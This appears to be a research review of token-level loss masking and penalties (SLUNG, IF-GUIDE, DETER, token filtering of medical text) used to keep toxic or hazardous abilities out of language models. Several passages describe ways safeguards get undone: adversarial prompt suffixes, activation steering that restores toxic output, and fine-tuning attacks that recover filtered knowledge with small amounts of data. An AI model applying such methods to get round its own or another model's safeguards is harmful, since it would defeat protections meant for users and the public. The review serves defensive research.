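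AlphaToken had the best balance on both models and on the larger Qwen-3.5-9B. In the Gemma ablation, using only the adaptation part raised the coding score to 65.5 and lowered general ability to 46.6. The average of the two was 56.1, compared with 56.2 for the full method, a difference within the spread between runs. The stability part therefore shifts the balance between coding and general ability more than it improves the average.

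Scoring tokens only by their own loss, without their effect on later tokens, gave an average of 54.7. Including that effect seems to help, even though a token still affects later ones when its loss is masked. Liu and colleagues don't test why, but tokens that later reasoning depends on may also be good ones for the model to learn to write.

They use the same scores in preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, and mask tokens in both responses. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average win rate on two tests of response quality was 17.6%, compared with 11.1% for the standard method and 15.9% for the best competing method. General ability was also slightly higher than with the standard method.

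### Behaviour outside the fine-tuning data

Developers who fine-tune a model may also want it to keep refusing harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues showed that further training can undo safeguards added after pretraining, so avoiding forgetting is partly a safety matter. But a mask chosen from fine-tuning data offers only indirect protection. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* points out that methods such as selective token masking limit how much the model changes on the translation examples but don't constrain its behaviour on other prompts. According to the paper's subtitle, general methods against forgetting don't preserve the ability to follow instructions specific to translation.

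The same objection applies to AlphaToken's stability part. Liu and colleagues estimate which parameters matter using 1,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data, so for a coding dataset they use coding questions. A parameter that matters only when a user asks for something dangerous could look unimportant. The four general benchmarks wouldn't reveal this problem, since they test knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. A direct check would be to give the model harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, with and without the mask.

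## SLUNG: toxic text kept as context but not learned as output

A model that moderates a forum has to recognise abuse but doesn't need to write it. Developers usually remove abusive text before pretraining, but Wang and colleagues argue that this leaves a model badly prepared for the abuse its users will send. Their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), keeps such text in the training data and changes the loss on the parts the model shouldn't learn to write. They tested it on toxic Reddit comments and on the names of invented authors, which stand in for copyrighted material that a model should know about without reproducing.

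### Two ways to treat a high-risk token

A classifier labels each token high-risk or low-risk. Low-risk tokens keep the ordinary loss $\ell_i$, and high-risk tokens get a replacement loss $u_i$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{low-risk}} \ell_i \;+ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{high-risk}} u_i$$

Masked SLUNG sets $u_i$ to zero. Unlikelihood SLUNG uses the unlikelihood loss,

$$u_i = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

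which is 0.01 when the model gives the token a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.3 at 90%. Minimising it pushes the probability down. In both versions the high-risk tokens stay in the input.

The unlikelihood loss acts most strongly on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. It lowers a token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability, in proportion to that probability, whereas the ordinary loss raises the logit in proportion to one minus the probability. This has an odd result when the classifier labels whole sentences, as in Wang and colleagues' toxicity experiment. Suppose the six-token passage is a sentence that the classifier flags.

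| Token | Probability | Unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 81.9% | 1.71 |
| "equals" | 22.3% | 0.25 |
| "because" | 13.5% | 0.15 |
| "derivative" | 1.8% | 0.02 |
| an insult | 0.7% | 0.01 |
| a random session code | 0.01% | 0.00 |

"The" contributes 80% of the total and the insult 0.3%, so the penalty mostly teaches the model not to write "the" at this point. A model that wrote insults fluently would give the insult a much higher probability, so the penalty would act on it strongly. A model that has read little abuse would have probabilities closer to those in the table.

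Masking has no such side effect, but it isn't neutral either. Suppose that 60% of the sentences that follow a certain kind of comment are abusive. Ordinary training teaches the model to start an abusive sentence there 60% of the time. If the training code masks the abusive sentences, only the openings of acceptable ones count towards the loss, and the model does best by giving them all the probability. In general, let $q(x)$ be the probability that token $x$ comes next in some context, and $r(x)$ the share of those occurrences that the classifier flags. The loss is then lowest when the model's probability is

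$$p(x) = \frac{q(x)\,\big(1-r(x)\big)}{\sum_v q(v)\,\big(1-r(v)\big)}$$

A token that the classifier always flags in that context ends up with zero probability, even though the loss never penalizes it. Wang and colleagues don't derive this, but it follows from their objective. The result doesn't hold inside a flagged sentence, where every token is masked and the denominator is zero. There, training gives no signal about how the sentence should continue, and the model relies on what it learned elsewhere. A prompt that stops halfway through an insult is therefore a harder test of masking than one that stops just before it.

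The model learns to recognize toxic text from the text that follows it. If one user insults another and the next comment is "That was uncalled for", the reply counts towards the loss, and the model predicts it better if its hidden states for the previous comment encode that it was an insult. Wang and colleagues write that the model is "forced to understand" the high-risk text, which is a little strong, because a reply that ignores the insult and talks about the weather may give the model no reason to represent the insult.

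### Toxic Reddit comments in the last stretch of pretraining

To test the method on toxicity, Wang and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo 1B from just before the end of pretraining and repeated the remaining 1,020 steps, about 4 billion tokens, with the original settings. They replaced randomly selected documents with Reddit threads from March to December 2023 that had failed the toxicity filter used for Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. The threads totaled about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the text. Repeating only the final steps kept each run to at most 36 hours on up to four GPUs. The researchers ran every method three times, using different threads each time.

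FastText, the small sentence classifier from the Dolma filter, gave each sentence a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and each token received its sentence's score. The table shows how each method treated the three resulting score bands. The control is the original finished model.

| Training | Not toxic (below 0.0001), 97M tokens | Possibly toxic (0.0001 to 0.99), 81M | Definitely toxic (above 0.99), 34M |
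|---|---|---|---|
| Control | absent | absent | absent |
| Low-risk baseline | ordinary loss | absent | absent |
| Toxic baseline | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | ordinary loss |
| Masked SLUNG | ordinary loss | masked | masked |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | ordinary loss | ordinary loss | penalised |

The middle band, which counts as possibly toxic, is so wide that it includes sentences with a score of 0.001, which the classifier rates as almost certainly harmless. Masked SLUNG therefore masks 115 million tokens, more than half of the Reddit text, and many of them are probably fine. This is sensible when a false flag only removes a training target. A false flag does more harm under the unlikelihood loss, because the model then trains against harmless text. Wang and colleagues found that penalising the middle band slightly hurt performance, so they gave it the ordinary loss. The two versions of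 SLUNG therefore differ both in which tokens they treat as high-risk and in how they treat them, and either could explain a difference in their results.

To measure toxic generation, the researchers had each model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model into toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, rated the continuations from 0 to 1. To measure how well each model recognizes toxicity, they trained a probe on the hidden states of its last layer to separate toxic from non-toxic comments. They used 8,000 examples from CivilComments, a set of rated online comments, for training and another 2,000 for testing. They evaluated the probe by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is chance level.

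The control generated the least toxic text and was the worst at recognising toxic comments. The toxic baseline generated significantly more toxic text than any other model. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxic comments better than the toxic baseline did, and no other method beat them on one measure without doing worse on the other.

The most informative comparison is between masked SLUNG and the low-risk baseline. Both models count the same kinds of Reddit sentence towards the loss, and they differ mainly in whether the surrounding toxic sentences are visible. The low-risk baseline recognised toxicity no better than the control, so the improvement under masking must come mostly from reading the toxic sentences as context. This is good evidence that toxic text can teach a model to recognise toxicity even when it is used only as context.

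It is less clear why masking should beat ordinary training on recognition. The toxic baseline was trained on the same toxic sentences and got the same kind of gradient from the text after them, plus the gradient from predicting the toxic words. The probe uses the last layer, which has to predict the next word and may therefore retain less general information about the comment. Probing the middle layers could test this.

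The generation test is also fairly mild. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, so each prompt gives one continuation. A model that would write abuse in one of ten sampled continuations could produce none in this test. Most chat services sample from the model's probabilities, so with enough users, some will see the unlikely continuations.

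The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 150,000 instruction-response examples. All of them became better at recognizing toxic text, and both versions of SLUNG kept the best trade-off. This makes the result more relevant to models used in products, which nearly always go through such training.

### More toxic text, and the cost of the penalty

In separate runs, Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 1 billion tokens, of which 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 million came from toxic Reddit threads. Recognition rose steadily with the amount of toxic text for both the toxic baseline and masked SLUNG, but toxic output rose much less with masking than with the baseline. Unlikelihood SLUNG did well with small amounts of toxic text but fell behind masking as the amount grew. The researchers interpret these results as a sign of scaling laws for high-risk data, but five amounts with one run each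 are weak evidence for that.

The penalty also made the model worse at predicting ordinary Reddit text. The table gives perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss over a whole text, so lower is better.

| Training | Unseen Dolma text | Unseen non-toxic Reddit text |
|---|---|---|
| Control | not applicable | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | 10.82 | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | 10.83 | 17.41 |
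| Masked SLUNG | 10.82 | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 10.83 | 17.91 |

No method affected perplexity on Dolma text. On Reddit text, exposure to the forum lowered perplexity by 1.64 under masking but by only 0.87 under the unlikelihood loss, so the penalty removed nearly half of what the model could have learned about harmless Reddit writing. The resulting perplexities, 17.14 with masking and 17.91 with the penalty, differ by about 0.04 in average loss per token, which is small but well outside the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved the model away from Reddit's style in general. A more specific possible reason is that, when whole sentences are labeled, most of the penalty in an abusive sentence falls on common words that harmless comments also need. A detector that flagged only the insulting words might avoid much of this effect, though nobody has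 run SLUNG with one.

### Facts about authors the model should not name

The second experiment used TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors, so the model couldn't have seen any of the facts before. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B for three passes on the answers alone and treated the tokens in the authors' names as high-risk. They then prompted the model with the questions, counted how often an answer contained any invented author's first or last name, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was completely or partially correct.

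| Training | Answers containing a name | Completely correct | Partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (OLMo 1B) | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model names authors so often because it copies the names from the questions. After masking, the model mostly uses "he" or "she" or leaves out the subject. For example, when asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, it answers that she is known for writing chick lit, without repeating her name.

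Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to write names is enough to suppress them, without any penalty. But the untrained model had no such incentive from TOFU either, and it wrote names in more than half of its answers, so training must have actively made names less likely. The most likely cause is that where an answer could continue with either a name or a pronoun, only the pronouns count as targets, so the model learns to prefer them.

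Suppressing names reduced accuracy somewhat. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, completely correct answers fell by about a quarter with masking and a fifth with the unlikelihood loss, though the two versions of SLUNG are within each other's error margins. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because a model that avoids names can't fully answer a question whose answer includes one. The judge's verdicts also add some uncertainty, because the researchers checked them against their own on only 15 responses, all from the model with ordinary fine-tuning, whose answers read quite differently from those of the SLUNG models.

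TOFU is easier than toxicity in one important way, because the name is only a few tokens long and the facts about the author sit in low-risk tokens that the model learns with the ordinary loss. The model only has to connect those facts to a name it can see. In a toxic thread, most of what the model should understand is inside the masked sentence. Copyrighted text looks more like the toxic case because the protected material comes in long passages. If a developer masked whole passages, the model could learn what they contain only from the commentary around them.

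The questions also give the name and ask for the facts, so a low rate of name generation shows that the model avoids repeating a name already in its prompt. A stricter test would describe an author's books and ask who wrote them.

### Penalising toxic tokens in models trained from scratch

Wang and colleagues did not train a model from scratch or try to attack one. They say that studying resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, will need control over the whole pretraining set. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, come closest to both training from scratch and testing attacks, but they use a penalty instead of a mask. They trained models of 160 million to about 1 billion parameters from scratch, with four passes over 1 billion tokens of web text.

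Their token scores come from influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training example had slightly more weight. Each token's score is its estimated effect on the probability of toxic completions minus its effect on harmless ones. The researchers penalised the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus. On those tokens, training minimises $\log p$, the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, a method called gradient ascent.

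Gradient ascent lowers a token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, so, unlike the unlikelihood loss, it acts hardest on tokens to which the model already assigns low probability. For the insult in the six-token passage, which has a probability of 0.7%, the push is nearly 150 times as strong as under the unlikelihood loss. The objective also has no minimum, because $\log p$ keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, whereas the unlikelihood loss levels off.

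Coalson and colleagues tested a model with the architecture of Pythia-1B, an open language model. For each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, they sampled 25 continuations and recorded the most toxic one.

| Training | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.585 | 59.1% | 18.74 |
| Toxic examples removed with a classifier | 0.375 | 35.7% | 18.58 |
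| Penalty on selected tokens | 0.118 | 6.5% | 22.22 |

The penalty worked far better than removing toxic examples, even though the filter used the same classifier as the toxicity evaluation. Perplexity rose by 19%, compared with 4% at the smallest size. Coalson and colleagues attribute the larger increase to having too little training data for the bigger models. When they applied the penalty to pretrained models for up to 800 million further tokens, a set-up closer to SLUNG's, toxicity fell by a factor of three to five and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

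Coalson and colleagues also looked inside the models and concluded that the penalised model avoids toxic concepts entirely, which seems to conflict with SLUNG's aim. They converted each layer's hidden states into next-token probabilities and found that the ordinary model began to favour toxic words around layer 10, while the penalised model never gave them more than 0.4% on average in any layer. But this technique measures whether a layer favours a toxic word as the next token, not whether the model recognises one in the prompt. Another of their results suggests that the penalised model still recognises toxic text. They took the difference between its average activations on toxic prompts and on harmless ones, and subtracting that difference during generation made its output toxic for every prompt. The model must therefore respond differently to the two kinds of prompt, and it apparently uses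 the difference to hold back toxic words. A probe like Wang and colleagues' would have settled the point, but they didn't fit one.

That result also points to a risk for open-weight models, because someone who can edit a model's activations can reverse the suppression. The penalty did help against an attacker who controls only the prompt. Coalson and colleagues searched automatically for strings that, when added to a prompt, made a chosen toxic completion more likely. The attack succeeded on 39% to 43% of prompts for a 410-million-parameter model with ordinary training or with later training on human preferences, and on 22% for the penalised model.

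In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested resistance to fine-tuning. They removed medical documents from the pretraining text and used gradient ascent on some of them at regular intervals throughout training. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker had to fine-tune on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model's loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as many tokens, but still only about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

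Glarou and Jaggi also compared penalising whole documents with penalising only the medical tokens in them. At 113 million parameters, the token-level penalty did less damage to biology, but it raised the fine-tuning needed to only 2.4 to 2.9 times the amount for filtering, compared with 3.05 times for the whole-document penalty. They suspect that errors in the token labels explain the smaller increase. The comparison also favours whole documents because the documents used were the most medical in the corpus and so contained little harmless text that a token-level penalty could leave unpenalised. They tried six other suppression losses, not including the unlikelihood loss, and none beat gradient ascent.

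These experiments all penalise the unwanted tokens, so they give little evidence about how a masked model holds up. Rathi and Radford have since pretrained models with loss masking, though they wanted to keep medical knowledge out rather than teach a model to recognise it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that masking the loss on a single marker token made a 120-billion-parameter model safer, for reasons its researchers call poorly understood. Masking may also leave some harm in place, since Yuan and colleagues found that a bad token can still do damage as context when its loss is removed.

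### Recognition that changes behaviour

A probe can find information in a model's hidden states that the model never uses. Developers want a model that recognises abuse to refuse, warn or moderate, but Wang and colleagues measured none of these behaviours for toxicity. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) counted refusals of hazardous and harmless biology questions, and found that models that had kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous ones. This supports the general idea behind SLUNG, but Lee and colleagues trained their models to write the hazardous answers whenever a special marker was present, which SLUNG is designed to avoid.

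A simpler alternative is to train on toxic text with the ordinary loss and detoxify the model afterwards. Li and colleagues did this with text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. According to The Decoder, models trained on a moderate amount of it did better under almost every later detoxification method, and resisted jailbreak prompts better once fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues' toxic baseline had general instruction training but no comparable detoxification, so its high toxicity may be a poor guide to how toxic a developer's finished model would be. The missing experiment would give a SLUNG model and a toxic baseline the same detoxification training, then attack both with jailbreak prompts and further fine-tuning.

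## Removing medical knowledge token by token

SLUNG suits text that a model should understand. But understanding instructions for making a weapon is itself dangerous, so a developer wants the filter to leave as little of the subject in the model as possible. Rathi and Radford pretrained models from scratch to compare three ways of doing this: discarding whole documents, masking the loss on individual tokens, and masking the loss while also removing those tokens from the input.

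### Medicine in place of weapons

Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget domain and biology as the closest retain domain, because models small enough for them to train have no dangerous abilities to measure. They defined medicine mainly by the topics in the exams they later used as tests. The definition covers symptoms, treatments, drugs, medical devices, human physiology, virology and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy, or biochemistry without a medical use.

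The models have 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and each trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. In early experiments with ordinary web text, even the largest models did poorly on medical tests, so a filter would have had no medical ability to remove. Small classifiers scored the tokens and the documents, and Rathi and Radford set each threshold to maximize the F1 score.

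Medical knowledge is hard to remove with a document filter because it appears in so many documents. Only about 23% of documents have no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens are medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, so at least 19% stayed in the corpus even though more than a tenth of their tokens were medical. The flagged documents were only about half medical, so removing them also removed a lot of non-medical text.

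### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford first measured each model's loss on held-out medical papers. A rise in loss is hard to interpret, so they converted it into compute. The compute slowdown is the compute that went into the filtered model, divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b(L_f)}$$

Here $C_f$ is the filtered model's training compute, $L_f$ is its loss on the forget domain, and $C_b(L_f)$ is the compute at which the unfiltered models reach that loss. (In their appendix they write the ratio the other way up, which would turn a slowdown of 100 into 0.01.)

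To find $C_b(L_f)$, they train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot loss against compute on log-log axes. The points fall close to a straight line, so they can interpolate between them. The numbers below are invented and lie exactly on such a line.

| Training compute, unfiltered models | Loss on medical text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.57 |
| 100 | 3.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 |

Suppose a filtered model uses 1,000 units of compute and ends with a medical loss of 3.57. An unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 100×. If the filtered model's loss were 3.70, an unfiltered model would need only 4.8 units, and the slowdown would be about 210×. Loss falls so slowly with compute that an extra 0.13 of loss roughly doubles the slowdown.

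For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Both filters became more effective as the models grew. Training tokens increase in proportion to parameters, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, the largest model trained with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 22 million parameters, and the one trained with document filtering does about as well as an unfiltered model of about 330 million.

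The 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain than the figure of 30. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million parameters and used about one nine-hundredth of the largest model's compute. A factor of 7,000 is well outside that range, so it seems to depend on extending the line beyond the trained models or on a smaller baseline. Rathi and Radford do list settings for a 13-million-parameter model, though they describe the series as starting at 61 million. Because the line is so flat, a small error in extending it would change the factor a lot.

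Loss on medical text is also a flawed measure of what a model knows. Masking and removal both take medical tokens out of the targets, so where a sentence could continue with either a medical word or an ordinary one, the model learns to prefer the ordinary one, much as the SLUNG models learned to write "he" instead of an author's name. This raises the loss on medical text whether or not the model has learned any medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the measure favours loss masking, so they also tested their largest models on questions.

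### Equal harm to medicine, less harm to biology

A filter can always raise the medical loss further by cutting more text, so a fair comparison needs models with the same medical loss. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered, using either the token classifier or the document classifier. At the same medical loss, the token-filtered models had lower biology loss than the document-filtered ones.

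On held-out educational pages, the token classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 and the document classifier 0.941, each measured against its own labels, so higher classifier accuracy doesn't explain this result. A document classifier can label nearly every page correctly and still discard biology that appears on the same page as medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested both kinds of filter on medicine, and the advantage looks smaller in their results. They measured how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to exam-style questions, compared with an unfiltered model. At 521 million parameters, discarding the most medical documents, 20% of the text, raised the loss by 1.37 for medicine and 0.40 for biology. Removing 15% of the tokens raised it by 2.61 and 0.72. Token removal nearly doubled the increase for medicine while cutting less text, but it also nearly doubled the increase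 for biology, so the ratio of the medicine increase to the biology increase hardly changed (3.4 for documents and 3.6 for tokens).

The two results are compatible. Glarou and Jaggi used one filtering rate for each method at that size, and a document filter strict enough to raise the medical loss by 2.61 might have raised the biology loss by much more than 0.72. But their figures suggest that a developer shouldn't expect token removal to leave a neighbouring subject completely unaffected.

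### Exams and open questions

Before the multiple-choice tests, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on 122,000 general questions to teach them the answer format. Every filtered model then scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one in the style of the American licensing exam. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on the American-style questions and on the medical part of MMLU. Scores on the humanities and other sciences changed little, though biology fell slightly with token filtering.

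Near-chance scores are a weaker result for a 1.8-billion-parameter model than they would be for a large one, because a model this small learns only a modest amount of medical knowledge even without filtering. Rathi and Radford had tried the same tests on smaller models and found even the unfiltered ones too weak to show whether filtering worked.

Open questions gave clearer results. The researchers trained the models to chat and asked them questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of common consumer health searches. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each response was fluent English, whether it tried to address the question, and whether it was factually correct. The correctness criterion was lenient, since a response could pass without answering the question.

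Rathi and Radford report two sets of figures. In the text, token filtering made responses 4 times less coherent and relevant and 10 times less correct. In the chart's caption, relevance and coherence fall by a factor of 3 and correctness by up to 20. The "up to" may mean that the caption describes whichever token method did worse, but that wouldn't explain its smaller factor for coherence. The effect is large either way. Document filtering did less damage, and all the models did about as well as the unfiltered one on ordinary instructions, though that comparison comes from a single run.

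They also print the answers to five randomly chosen questions, one of which is how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model correctly names contaminated food. The document-filtered model also connects botulism with food but gets the toxins wrong. The model trained with masking lists bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, which sounds like an answer about bulimia. That would make sense, because the definition of medicine leaves out mental illness, so the model probably trained on unmasked text about eating disorders. The model trained with removal describes botulism as a new cell formed by cell division.

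A filtered model's ignorance is not always obvious from its answers. The removal model's answer about lung cancer is that it can be cured and that the lungs should be kept out of sunlight. Most readers would recognize this as absurd, but the masked model's description of arterial blood clots as an infection of the heart and liver could fool some people. A developer who filters out a subject still has to train the model to decline questions about it.

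### Recovering the subject by fine-tuning

Rathi and Radford also simulated an attacker with access to the weights by fine-tuning their models on medical papers. They chose the learning rate that worked fastest for each model and measured how much text it needed to match the unfiltered model's medical loss.

The experiments included RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) for comparison. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining, and earlier tests had ranked RMU among the best. It fine-tunes the model so that its hidden states on medical text move towards a random vector, while its hidden states on other text, here old books from Project Gutenberg, stay close to what they were.

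Before the fine-tuning attack, the RMU model had a medical loss of 10.73, about three times that of the model with token removal and close to the roughly 11.5 expected from guessing evenly among the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Fine-tuning removed most of that loss within a few steps, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. At 1.8 billion parameters, recovering medical knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal.

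Masking and removal flagged the same tokens and left the same targets in the loss, so they differ only in whether the model reads the medical words. Removal took more than four times as much fine-tuning to undo as masking did. A model trained with masking still adjusts how it processes "thrombus" whenever that helps it predict an ordinary word later on the page, which seems to make the medical knowledge easier for an attacker to restore.

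Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison on models with up to 1 billion parameters, but without loss masking. The table gives the fine-tuning needed to recover medical knowledge as a multiple of the amount needed after document filtering, so the 1.8-billion-parameter row is the result above divided by 1.5.

| Study and model size | Loss masking | Token removal | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | 2.0 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
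| Glarou and Jaggi, 113 million | not tested | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 224 million | not tested | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 521 million | not tested | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion | not tested | 2.2 | 1.5 |

RMU does better in the later study because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model that had already been through document filtering, so there was less medical knowledge to suppress. Token removal beat document filtering in both studies, but by a much smaller factor in the later one. Its lead also grew with model size, partly because Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of tokens at the largest size and 15% at the others. The studies also differ in the optimizer and in how they set the thresholds, and no one has run the smaller study's recipe at 1.8 billion parameters.

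The results also depend on when the attack stops. A model attacked until it matches the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers may still answer medical questions worse. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, the model with token removal still had a higher loss on medical questions than the one with document filtering. By then its loss on those questions was about the same as that of the model trained with gradient ascent, which at 1 billion parameters had needed nine times as much text to reach the same loss on papers.

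Undoing any of these defences takes little data in absolute terms. At 1 billion parameters, Glarou and Jaggi needed 0.23 million tokens of medical papers, or a few dozen articles, to undo token removal. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, put the data needed for recovery in Rathi and Radford's experiments at under 0.2% of the pretraining tokens. For their largest model, that would be at most about 73 million tokens.

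Filtering also has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that masking was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through pretraining. They see an advantage in this for companies that keep their weights private. Such a company could offer the public a filtered model and train a copy further on the missing text for vetted users, without starting again.

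### Refusing medical questions

Earlier studies had found that models trained on less toxic text were harder to train to respond well to toxic requests. Removing medical knowledge could easily cause a similar problem, since a model without it might fail to identify medical questions.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse HealthSearchQA questions in one sentence and respond normally to ordinary instructions. They took the ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general collection, after removing its medical questions. They then counted refusals on new questions from both sets, over three runs with different random seeds.

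| Training | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly above its rate on ordinary instructions | Nearly as many as on medical questions |

The researchers say that token filtering makes alignment easier, but this applies only to removal, because masking left the model about as easy to train as an unfiltered one. When they trained the models to produce a special refusal token instead of a sentence, removal again worked much better than masking, which matched the unfiltered model. Document filtering did better than before, with few refusals of ordinary instructions, so its poor result in the main test may be largely due to the details of that test.

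Their explanation is that refusing a filtered subject is simpler than refusing toxic requests. A model trained on data with medicine removed has rarely seen medical words, so it only has to learn to refuse when the words are unfamiliar. Toxic requests mostly use words the model has seen in harmless sentences, so it can't rely on unfamiliarity to recognize them. This also fits the difference between the two token methods, because medical words are familiar to a masked model, which has seen them as context.

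The researchers tested the idea by training probes on the models' hidden states. The probes could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well after filtering as without it, and the small gap closed as the models grew. The researchers then trained probes to distinguish two medical subjects, neurology and infectious disease, using preprints from medRxiv. If a token-filtered model only registers that medical text is unfamiliar, it should struggle here, since both subjects are equally unfamiliar. The token-filtered model did much worse than both the unfiltered and the document-filtered models. This second test supports the explanation, though it used only the smallest models, with 61 million parameters.

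A developer therefore couldn't easily teach such a model to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infections. Refusal based on unfamiliarity is imprecise, and the refusal test was undemanding because consumer health questions are easy to tell apart from requests to write a poem or plan a trip. Biology questions would have been much harder to distinguish from health questions, and they are what a developer of a filtered model would worry about refusing by mistake. Within biology, the models that Lee, Han and Yun tested refused more selectively when they had kept more hazardous knowledge. The two results are compatible if unfamiliarity is enough to tell subjects apart but knowledge becomes necessary near the boundary between them.

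### What changes with scale

In the same experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but larger models also needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover medical knowledge. The first result seems encouraging for frontier developers, whose models have far more than 1.8 billion parameters, but the second complicates it. Marosi and Antal explain why both can happen.

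They masked the loss on the tokens that exercise one narrow skill but left those tokens in the input. This is loss masking with a rule, instead of a classifier, choosing the tokens. In one experiment, the models learned chess from game records, and the skill was responding to check. A model that never trained to predict those moves put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. But models still learned much of the skill from the rest of the games, which taught them what a good move looks like. Even models trained only on games without a single check gave the reply actually played the highest rank among the legal ones in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on everything.

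As a model improves, direct training on a skill adds more than the rest of the corpus can supply, so the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one widens, which appears as a larger compute slowdown. But a better model also learns the missing skill faster once its data are restored. In 7-billion-parameter models trained on web text, Marosi and Antal masked the names of national capitals in the loss and restored them at several points during training. The table gives the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed accuracy, as a share of the number a model needs from scratch.

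| Restored at | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Third-last checkpoint | 15% | 22% |
| Second-last checkpoint | 11% | 12% |
| Last checkpoint | 1.8% | 1.1% |

At three earlier checkpoints, neither run reached the level. Marosi and Antal ruled out that a well-trained model learns anything quickly. When they shuffled the capitals so that each country had a wrong one, the final model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn the false list as the true one, compared with only 1.3 times as many for a model trained from scratch.

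Filtering documents about a whole subject gave a similar result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with only 3% of the usual text about the programming language Rust predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model. Further training on unfiltered text closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. This was one run, and Rust resembles other programming languages that were common in the model's training text. Medicine has less in common with related subjects, and a specific laboratory protocol may have even less.

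The chess experiments also support filtering over unlearning. Models that had never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned it and then lost it through gradient ascent or a method like RMU. But unlearned skills are easy to recover, and filtered skills also become easier to recover as the model gets better at everything else.

Rathi and Radford say the trend they found could reverse. A large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that the classifier misses, in which case filtering would become more effective with scale up to some size and less effective after that. They call for tests on models larger than 7 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues had already tested document filtering at nearly that size.

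Medicine is also an unusual stand-in because it takes up nearly a fifth of the documents in the corpus. Text about weapons is rare, so a filter for it has far fewer examples to find, and each one it misses may matter more. Chen and colleagues filtered real weapons text, but by the document and with a much smaller effect. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies filtering in ESM-2, a protein model, by training it at several sizes and levels of filtering, then measuring how hard it is to recover the lost ability. Developers of biological models already filter real data. For example, the corpus for Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans.

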